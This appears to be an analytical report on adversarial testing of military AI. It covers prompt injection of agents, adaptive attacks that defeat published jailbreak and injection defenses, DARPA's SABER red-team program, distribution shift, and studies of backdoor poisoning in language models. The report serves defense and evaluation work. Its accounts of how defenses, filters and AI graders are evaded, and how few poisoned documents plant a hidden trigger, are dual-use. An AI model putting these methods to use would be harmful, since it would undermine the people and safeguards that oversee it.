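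The damage depends on what the model can do. If it only summarizes reports, hidden instructions can mislead whoever relies on the summary. If it can also send messages or delete files, the instructions can make it act for the enemy. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* that the Army's Project Griffin aims to build AI agents that take in data from network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. An intruder can influence some of what those sensors record. An Army official said that if adversaries attacked vulnerable agents, "now we're exposed."

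Both weaknesses are adversary-dependent, because success depends on how well the attackers know the model, how often they can try and how long they have. (Enemies can also corrupt the data from which a model learns, but that calls for different tests.)

### Attackers who adapt

The cheapest way to test for these weaknesses is to collect known attacks, run them all and count how many succeed. Anyone can repeat the test and easily compare results across models.

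*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how informative such a count is, using 12 published defenses for language models against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Developers commonly test such defenses with fixed collections of old attacks, or with general attack programs that aren't adapted to the defense.

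Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt by seeing how the defended model responded to each attempt and revising it. Three of their four methods were automatic. One used the model's internal mathematics to guide the changes, another trained a language model by trial and error to write better attacks, and the third kept the most promising attacks and varied them over many rounds. For the fourth, they held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers chose an automatic method to suit each defense and checked the successful attacks by hand.

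| Kind of defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defenses) | Adds instructions, or marks which text to trust | Above 95 percent for all three |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96 percent for one, 100 percent for two |
| Filtering (4) | Uses a separate model to screen inputs or outputs | 71 percent for one, above 90 percent for three |
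| Secret checks (2) | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 95 percent for one; attackers got past the other in every case |

Two of the prompting defenses had let through as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks. One of the specially trained models had a reported failure rate of 2 percent against fixed attacks, which rose to 96 percent against adaptive ones. These percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers tested them on different tasks.

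Testing a system against a collection of old attacks is closer to a compliance check than to an adversarial assessment, because it covers only attacks somebody has already thought of. Developers can also train on the collection, which makes a good score even less informative.

People were still better attackers than the automatic search. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A small red team could do much worse than such a large group. If each of 500 people had an independent 1 percent chance of finding a way in, at least one would almost certainly succeed, but a six-person team would fail about 94 percent of the time. The comparison also dates from October 2025, and newer AI models may have narrowed the gap.

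These success rates probably overstate what an enemy could do to a military system. The researchers assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their attack on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an enemy would not normally see. But secrecy alone may not help much. Against the secret check, which has a 95 percent rate in the table, attackers who knew nothing about the defense still succeeded 76 percent of the time.

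Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters because they block unsophisticated attacks. Difficulty grades like those in a cyber report would show this benefit, which a single success rate against the strongest attacker would miss.

The skills a red team needs also depend on the model. With image models, researchers found that simple algorithms that need little computing power beat most defenses far more effectively than people could. A team attacking the launcher model from the earlier example would therefore need programmers who can run such algorithms and people who can make the resulting pattern work on a real vehicle. A team attacking a language model needs people who are good at inventing misleading text.

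AI testers have an advantage over cyber testers because they can copy a model and attack the copy for months on many computers without endangering a ship or interrupting an operation. This eases the shortage of time that limited so many cyber tests. But the copy does not include the camera, the weather or the crew, so testers still need to run some attacks in the field.

A skilled team can therefore stand in for the enemy, as long as it can change its methods. But as Nasr and colleagues stress, failed attacks cannot prove that a defense is robust, and the same is true in cyber tests.

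### DARPA's attempt to build an AI red team

The National Security Agency certifies the red teams for cyber tests. In March 2025, no organization in the Defense Department had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for potential contractors. There was also no test ground where a team could combine physical, cyber and digital attacks. The closed network that the operational test office arranged for AI in fiscal 2023 suits attacks on software, but testers can't use it for physical attacks, such as draping netting over a launcher.

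Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer, manages SABER at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). His briefing compared AI testing with the six phases of cyber testing in the 2020 edition of the department's guidebook. For AI, the early phases existed only as concepts or isolated searches for vulnerabilities, and the later ones, including the adversarial assessment, did not exist.

SABER is meant to produce an AI red team, with its own tools and procedures, that others can copy. Under the plan in DARPA's call for proposals (2025), which has the same title as the briefing, contractors develop attack techniques and combine them in a toolkit. A government team then uses the toolkit against existing systems that other research groups provide. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that the operational test office, the National Security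 Agency and U.S. Cyber Command were among those involved.

The program consists of two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make a small rotary-wing drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools, to set a baseline.

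The team can manipulate the surroundings, interfere with sensors or break into the computers that train and run the model, but the attack must work through the AI. For example, breaking in to change the input to a vehicle's model counts, but hacking the steering directly does not.

DARPA planned to give the attackers no passwords, backdoors or copies of the model in advance. According to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) about the program, the experiments will also vary how much the attackers know about the system, to measure how much access matters. GAO's 2018 cyber report had no such measurement, which is partly why program officials and testers could dispute how realistic the tests were.

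DARPA scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The goal is to raise R by 40 percent between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

Suppose the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.6, so that R is about 1.67. If the team cuts both time and cost to about 0.34, R rises by 40 percent. The team would then meet its goal without doing any more damage, since the vehicle would still travel at 60 percent of its normal speed. A cheaper attack is a real danger because more enemies could afford it, but a commander would need to see P separately. Bastian's briefing also calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, which is easy to misread because 1/R falls as the attacks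 get more effective.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results. SAM Daily's copy of the award notice (2026) lists a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems dated February 1, 2026. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. If the 24-month schedule began in February, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027. Results may also remain unpublished because contractors need DARPA's approval to publish and part of the work is secret.

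Even if SABER succeeds, it will not produce a team to test for hidden instructions, because it excludes language models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already testing language models but neglecting the older kinds of machine learning used in battlefield systems.

### A threat with no track record

In a cyber test, the red team portrays a validated threat, which intelligence agencies base on what they know about real adversaries. For AI, the agencies have little to base a threat on. DARPA's web page describes the operational risks of attacks on AI as "largely unknown" because nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

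Most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that the researchers had complete control over the data and could see the model's inner workings. In the field, a printed pattern meant to fool a model has to work from different angles, through glare and rain, while the camera moves. DARPA's call for proposals treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what a real attack could achieve and leaves open how close one would come.

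The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that enemies are not trying. The records look the same whether the model misses a launcher by chance or because of a pattern meant to fool it. Cyber defenders had a similar problem when they mistook an attack for one of their system's routine crashes. Intelligence agencies may also know about attacks they have not made public.

Without a validated threat, testers can define attackers by how much access they have to the model. A *white-box* attacker has the whole model, including its learned parameters, while a *black-box* attacker can only send it inputs and see the outputs. DARPA plans to use both levels, plus an intermediate *gray-box* level and a more restricted *hidden-box* level. Planners can then ask how an enemy might get each level of access. Someone who recovers a crashed drone may be able to extract its model, and anyone with an account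 can practice attacks on a commercial language model.

In a cyber table top, the opposing team may assume a highly capable attacker if intelligence is too limited. AI testers could do the same, but if they assume only the strongest attacker, most systems may fail, as all 12 defenses did for Nasr and colleagues. A commander choosing between two systems would learn little if both failed. Results for attackers at several levels of capability would be more useful. Suppose one drone fails only against a white-box attacker and another fails even against an attacker who has only a printer. The first is clearly safer, even if nobody knows which attacker it will face.

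Intelligence analysts could still judge whether an enemy is likely to have a copy of the model and whether the enemy is recruiting people with the right skills. They can offer a cyber red team more than this, because they can sometimes describe methods that an adversary has used.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on the Air Force, suggests red teams' findings as another source of threats. Testers could start with these immediately, but the tests could come to reflect what American red teams find interesting rather than what an enemy would do.

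### From a wrong label to a missed launcher

The third assumption, that testers can measure the harm to a mission, holds up best. SABER measures a vehicle's speed and the share of missions a drone completes, both of which the systems' developers already use as measures. The program also counts the effect on the decisions of a human "on-the-loop", who supervises the system and can step in.

That person can make an attack much less harmful or much more so. In the earlier example, the launcher model searched 1,000 photographs, 50 of which showed a launcher. It flagged 100 photographs, 40 of them correctly. Now add an operator who has time to look at 200 photographs, starting with the flagged ones and then picking others at random. The operator recognizes the launcher in 90 percent of the photographs that show one. (All these figures are invented.)

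With no attack, the operator looks at the 100 flagged photographs and then at 100 of the other 900. That second 100 contains about one of the 10 launchers the model missed, so the operator sees about 41 launchers in total and recognizes 37.

An enemy could cover the launchers with patterned netting, which halves the model's recall. Or it could set out decoys that fool the model but not a person, causing 300 more false alarms. The crew might also stop trusting the model and switch it off.

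| Condition | Model's recall | Model's precision | Launchers the operator finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 40% | 37 of 50 |
| Netting | 40% | 25% | 22 of 50 |
| Decoys | 80% | 10% | 18 of 50 |
| Model switched off | – | – | 9 of 50 |

The decoys do more harm than the netting, even though they don't change the model's recall. The operator now has time to check only half of the 400 flagged photographs, and so never looks at half of the launchers the model found. Testers who reported only recall would conclude that the decoys had no effect.

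Switching the model off is the worst choice in this example, because even under attack the model directs the operator to more launchers than a random search would. The crew could easily make that mistake. In one of GAO's cases, operators had stopped paying attention to an intrusion detector that always showed red. Testers therefore need to run the mission both with and without the AI to find out when a crew should stop using it.

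The example assumes that the operator stays equally alert throughout. Real operators may tire after a hundred false alarms, or look less carefully at photographs the model has not flagged. Only a trial with typical users can measure this. Such a trial is easy to repeat, since testers can show the same photographs, with and without the netting, to dozens of operators. Repeating an attack on an artillery network that often would take far more time and money.

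Harm from hidden instructions is harder to measure. If a model deletes a file or sends a message, testers can count it. If it leaves one sentence out of an intelligence summary, the effect depends on whether an officer would have acted on that sentence. Testers may then have to rely on experts to rate the harm as minor, major or severe. They also cannot safely leave the scoring to another AI model, because Nasr and colleagues found that such graders can be fooled too.

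### Repairs that need a new test

An administrator can change a default password, and cyber testers can then confirm that the old one no longer works. But when a model mistakes a launcher under camouflage netting for a bush, the error comes from many learned parameters at once, so there is no single setting to correct.

If engineers retrain the model on pictures of netted launchers, it may learn to recognize that netting, but this is little evidence that it will recognize a slightly different pattern. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that models can be sensitive to small changes in input, which makes it hard to generalize from any one test. The three specially trained language models in the study by Nasr and colleagues had the same trouble with new attacks. The researchers note that training has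 produced meaningful robustness only when developers generate new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack they used.

If testers only repeat the attack that worked before, they may approve a repair that an enemy can get around in a day. They have to let the red team adapt its attacks to the repaired model, which makes a retest nearly as demanding as the original test.

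Retraining can also make the model worse at something else, a trade-off that changing a password doesn't involve. Suppose retraining raises recall on netted launchers from 40 to 70 percent but lowers recall on uncovered ones from 80 to 75 percent. The unit then finds more launchers overall only if the enemy covers more than one in seven of them. Testers therefore have to repeat the ordinary performance tests as well as the attack. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) expect retraining to be a common change to fielded systems and call for reassessment after every major change.

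Engineers can also change what surrounds the model. A filter can screen incoming text, though Nasr and colleagues found that filters could not catch many of the successful attacks without blocking a lot more harmless text. A program can require a person's approval before the model deletes a file, or a unit can send a second sensor to check a suspicious area. These repairs limit the damage without making the model harder to fool, and testers can check them much as they would a cyber repair.

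SABER will do little to show how well these defenses work. Its teams will share their findings with the owners of the systems they attack, but improving the defenses is outside the program's scope.

### Whether AI needs its own attack test

AI weaknesses that depend on an attacker may be ordinary cyber problems, since some of the best fixes are ordinary security controls. An attacker designing an altered input usually benefits from having a copy of the model or being able to query it, and good network security can prevent both. The National Academies expected the Air Force to rely on cyber defenses for this. Hidden instructions also resemble an old security problem, in which a program treats untrusted data as a command. The traditional remedy is to limit what the program can do.

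The Department of Defense has begun to fit AI into its cyber rules. Its guidance adapts the standard cyber risk process to AI systems, and a July 2025 department briefing lists an AI appendix for the guidebook on developmental cyber testing. A separate AI test would compete for the same scarce red teams and add another review to programs that already face many. Kapusta and colleagues, some of whom work in the department's AI office, complain that separate reviews make developers repeat tests and write several versions of the same report.

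But network security does not stop someone from hanging netting over a launcher, and hidden instructions can arrive in an email that meets the firewall's rules. As in the earlier cyber tests, the system could fail even with the controls in place.

Kapusta and colleagues describe how two groups could each approve their part of a robot and both miss such a failure, leaving the robot unsafe. The penetration team looks for familiar software flaws and does not consider altered inputs. The safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but does not ask whether a misleading pattern could make the robot swerve.

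This reply makes a strong case for specialist attackers and separate measures, but a weaker one for a separate test event, because many realistic attacks would combine hacking with fooling the AI. An enemy might break into a contractor's server, copy the launcher model and use it to design the netting. If cyber and AI testers worked separately, the cyber testers might stop once they had the file, while the AI testers might assume they had it from the start. A joint team could find out whether an enemy can both steal the model and use it to design the netting, and how many launchers the operator would then miss.

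## Testing AI weaknesses that depend on data

A red team that attacks an AI system during a mission can show how an enemy might mislead it. But the team will usually miss faults that come from the system's training data or that appear only when the theater looks different from the test range.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system processes in use and the data on which its developers trained and tested it. It can happen without an enemy's involvement, such as when an army moves from a desert to a forest or a drone gets a new camera. *Data poisoning* is an attack in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. The attacker may have finished years before the weapon reaches a tester, but the harm stays in the model.

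### From desert to forest

Suppose the hypothetical program that recognizes vehicles in aerial photographs does as badly in forest as it did in snow, with 60 percent accuracy against 95 percent in desert. If nine-tenths of the test pictures show desert, it again scores 91.5 percent in the test. If the unit then goes to a region where six pictures in ten show forest, accuracy falls to

0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74 percent.

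The error rate triples, from 8.5 to 26 percent. If the requirement was 85 percent accuracy, the program would pass its test but fall short on the mission. It would meet the requirement only where at least five in seven pictures show desert.

Testers can partly solve this problem by reporting the accuracy for each kind of terrain, so that a commander can work out the figure for the actual mission. But the figure is least reliable for the terrain with the fewest test pictures. In a test with 1,000 pictures, only 100 would show forest. If the program got 60 of those right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its forest accuracy would run from about 50 to 70 percent, and its accuracy on the mission could be from about 68 to 80 percent. Testing with 400 desert pictures and 600 forest ones instead would narrow the range for the mission to roughly 71 to 77 percent. But the planners would have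 to know before they collected the pictures that the program would be used in forest.

The calculation also assumes that all forests are alike. The program might do much worse in a foggy pine forest than in the one the testers photographed, and reweighting the old results would not reveal this. Engineers can't find out by inspecting the model, either. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing of AI notes that image models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning. It lists the complex dependence of a model's output on its training data as one reason testers struggle to generalize from particular tests.

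Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a drop of this kind in an experimental target-recognition program, in remarks reported by Defense One in December 2021. The developers had first used a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When they gave the program data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about 25 percent of the time. It still reported 90 percent confidence in its answers, so a crew could not have relied on it to warn them of the errors. Simpson was describing one experiment, for which there is no published test report. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so his account does not show which caused the failure.

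Testers of ordinary weapons have trouble covering all the conditions too. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, the operational test office listed limited coverage of arctic and tropical environments among the common reasons for attaching conditions to its approval of test documents. Engineers can make up some of the gap for a truck by using a cold chamber, but testing the recognition program requires real or simulated pictures of those environments.

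Distribution shift can also occur between simulation and combat. A joint aircraft survivability program managed by the operational test office has developed machine learning algorithms that warn crews of incoming missiles. In a large set of simulated engagements, the new algorithms recognized known missiles faster and more accurately than those now in service. The office thinks they deserve further development. Their advantage in combat would depend on how closely the simulated missiles resemble real ones and how many of the enemy's missiles are already known.

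### How few documents it takes

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can post. One might expect that the more text a model learns from, the more an attacker would have to plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. In this case, the models produced gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in their input.

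The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the poison enough to matter. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model. The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference there.

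Poisoned documents this rare would be hard to find by hand. They averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), and the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, the training data held about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. To have a 95 percent chance, the inspector would have to read about 1.9 million.

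But 250 documents is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output partly because they could measure it without further training, and an attacker who wanted a model to do something more complicated might need more documents. They separately trained a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that behavior. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Their models were also much smaller than today's leading ones.

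In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They poisoned only the initial training text of three models, with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor survived and was stronger in the larger models. In their main experiments, the poison made up 0.1 percent of the text, a far larger share than 250 documents would be.

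The poisoned models did as well as clean ones at ordinary tasks, which is more worrying for testers. On a set of standard tests, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean model 58.3 percent. A secret test set of the kind the Defense Department now requires could reveal that a model does badly in forests if the set includes pictures of forests, but it would reveal a backdoor only if it happened to include the trigger.

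Other results are less alarming. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to make models prefer one answer over another by planting comments in public discussions. The comments shifted the models' preferences, but after later training, models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent of the shift, and a model with 65 million kept about 40 percent. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a poison for fine-tuning data. Its effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples, but no screening method they tried reliably removed the poison.

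Greater size made a backdoor more durable in one experiment and a planted preference less durable in another. The kind of behavior may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different models, data and training methods. None of them involved a weapon or a program that recognizes vehicles. They show that poisoning can work without affecting ordinary test scores, but a program manager could not use them to calculate how much poisoned data a particular military system could tolerate.

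### Tests of a delivered system

The cyber precedent is weakest for these faults. Cyber testers examine a delivered configuration, with specific versions of the hardware and software, on a specific network, with a specific crew. They can attack it, have the program office fix it, and attack it again. Poisoning happens before there is a system to deliver, and distribution shift can happen long after delivery, even if nobody changes the system.

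The operational test office's 2014 memo on cyber testing includes "training" in its definition of a system, but this refers to the training of troops. The definition does not mention the data from which software learns. That was reasonable when few weapons contained such software, but what counts as part of the system has since expanded to include this data.

Some cyber practices do look beyond the finished product. Three of them come closest to the problems of AI data:

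| Cyber practice | Does it reach training data? | Who is likely to hold the data? | What would trigger a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the supply chain for bad parts | Only if the program treats data as a part | Suppliers, including the firms that label pictures | Discovery of a bad part or supplier |
| Assessing the software factory | Only data that developers store or process there | The factory or the contractor that runs it | A change to the factory |
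| Assessing the risk of each software release | Indirectly, when retraining leads to a release | The developer | A new release |

The most natural comparison for data poisoning is a supply chain attack, since a poisoned training image resembles a chip tampered with at the factory. The comparison is not encouraging, because the cyber tests that GAO reviewed in 2018 left out counterfeit parts.

Data would also be harder to check than chips. An engineer who suspects a chip can remove it, examine it and install another. A model has no separate part that corresponds to a poisoned picture, so engineers who find the picture later may have to retrain the model without it. By then, several programs may have built on the same model.

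The operational test office's advice to assess software factories comes closer, because it concerns the place where developers make the product. If a program trains its model in such a factory, the assessors could check who can alter the training data and whether anyone would notice. They could also plant harmless marked pictures to see whether the developers' screening catches them. This would be fairly similar to a red team's attack, aimed at the people and tools that prepare the data.

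It would not help with pictures that someone poisoned before the factory bought them, or reveal that a secure collection contained too few pictures of forests. Data must be both secure and representative, but cyber assessors are trained to check only for security.

Testers can also recommend an assessment for years without it being done. The Air Force is gradually installing new software, known as Block 20, in the centers from which commanders plan and direct air operations. In each annual report from fiscal 2022 to 2024, the operational test office recommended an assessment of the Block 20 supply chain, including the environments where developers write and distribute the software. The Air Force still had not tested the supply chain in fiscal 2025. In February 2025, a cyber team visited a center with Block 20 installed, but operational constraints, administrators' decisions and poor support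 from the program office kept the team from collecting usable data. Testers who had this much trouble at a government site can hardly count on getting access to a contractor's training data.

The 2014 memo's rule on software releases deals with change more directly. It calls for a risk assessment of each release, which suits retraining well because a retrained model normally arrives as a new release. The service test agency would only have to include the training data in its assessment and ask what the developers had added or removed.

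But the rule requires a risk assessment only when the contractor delivers something, so it doesn't require one when the unit with the recognition program moves to the forest. The Navy's questions about repeat cyber tests have a similar gap. They cover repairs, new attack paths and new threats, and the answer to all three could be no even as accuracy fell from 91.5 to 74 percent. Testers of AI also need to ask whether the place, season, sensor or targets have changed. The department's AI manual now requires programs to set triggers for retesting in advance, but each program chooses its own.

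### Keeping records of the data

A program could require a record of where each batch of training data came from, who labeled it and which models were trained on it. Cyber specialists already use a similar record, the *software bill of materials*, which lists the components of a piece of software so that its owner can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it.

The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* analyzes 420 private-sector responses to questions on subjects including supply chain security tools and outside assessment. In industry responses described by MeriTalk, most companies were willing to provide software bills of materials. Companies also mentioned limited resources, trouble seeing into their own supply chains, and the lack of a standard way to attest that they had met the requirements. All three problems would probably be worse for data. A list of 155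 million documents would be far longer than a list of software components, so a data record would have to describe whole batches.

The main objection is that a record of where data came from does not show whether the data are safe. An entry for "public web pages" could be accurate and still cover all 250 poisoned documents. Developers would therefore also have to screen the contents, and screening is unreliable. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most versions of the filters detected none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed most of them.

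Records are more useful once somebody has found a problem. If investigators learn that a labeling firm had a foreign agent on its staff, a program with good records can identify the models trained on pictures the firm labeled, rather than having to suspect every model it owns. Records also help with distribution shift, where their limitations matter less because nobody has to detect a hidden enemy. An accurate count of desert and forest pictures is enough for a program to warn a commander that its model was trained on few forest pictures.

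### Rights to the data

Testers cannot use records or data that the contractor is entitled to withhold, and even under the AI manual, their access depends on the contract.

With the data, testers could measure how much their own pictures differ from the developer's, look for conditions missing from the data, and check that the secret test set does not overlap with the training set. They could also keep the data in case the company went out of business or the program changed contractors. The government would pay least if it negotiated for all this before choosing a supplier, because afterward the company can charge as much as the government is willing to pay to avoid starting again.

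Companies have a serious objection, because a carefully labeled collection of training data may be worth more to them than the model, and a leak would help their competitors. Firms with good commercial customers might decline to bid, leaving the department with fewer models to choose from. The department would also have to store and protect the data, and a central collection of training data for American weapons would be an attractive target.

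A program could ask for less by letting the company keep the data and run the testers' searches on it under observation. This would answer simple questions, such as how many pictures show snow. It would protect less well against poisoning, because the testers would be relying on the company's own computers and would see only what they thought to ask about.

Neither arrangement works well for a general-purpose language model. Its developer may have collected text from millions of websites and may not own much of it. The Defense Department may be one customer among many, with little power to change the terms. Even with full access, testers would have more text than they could read. The right to see the results of the developer's own checks and to run further tests on the model may be more useful than rights to the data.

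### Monitoring in use

The remaining remedy is to watch how the system performs in the field. The operational test office plans to work with companies and programs to build diagnostics into software-heavy systems to find operational problems early.

For the recognition program, a unit could have an analyst spend perhaps an hour a week checking 50 random pictures, and call for a retest if the program got nine or more wrong. If accuracy had fallen from 91.5 to 74 percent, the check would catch the drop in the first week about 93 percent of the time.

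The drawback is false alarms. Even if accuracy stayed at 91.5 percent, bad luck would produce nine or more errors in about 2.4 percent of weeks. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is around 71 percent. A unit could raise the limit, but it would then be slower to notice a real decline. It could instead respond to the first alarm by checking another 200 pictures, and ask for a full retest only if those results were also poor.

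The check also requires an analyst who knows the right answers, so it works better for trucks on a road than for hidden launchers. Units can partly compensate by monitoring the model's inputs instead of its outputs. For example, they can notice that most pictures now show trees without having to find the launchers. But such a monitor measures only how unfamiliar the pictures are, so it may give an alert for a harmless change in the light and fail to detect a small change that ruins the model's performance.

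Judging whether a model has recognized a vehicle correctly is harder than counting software crashes, and programs have struggled even with the simpler task. The software for air operations centers, for example, has long been required to report data on its stability, reliability and availability. The operational test office recommended a way to meet this requirement in each annual report from fiscal 2022 to 2024, and had to repeat the recommendation for fiscal 2025.

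The pace of software repairs suggests that fixing the problems monitoring finds will be slow. Officials at one weapons program told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of their release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some weapons could receive updates only when they returned to specific locations. A unit in the forest might have to spend a season using a model it knows is unreliable, perhaps with people checking every picture.

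Monitoring does little to catch poisoning before it causes harm, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. An enemy can withhold the trigger until a critical moment.

Monitoring can even make poisoning easier. The obvious fix for distribution shift is to retrain the model on pictures from the new theater, which gives the enemy a way to tamper with the training data because it controls part of what the drones photograph there. It could park vehicles with an unusual marking where analysts were likely to label them as harmless. To guard against this, a program would have to record where its own field pictures came from and check them before training, as it would with pictures from an outside source. These steps would delay the new model, which the unit has asked for because the old one is already failing.
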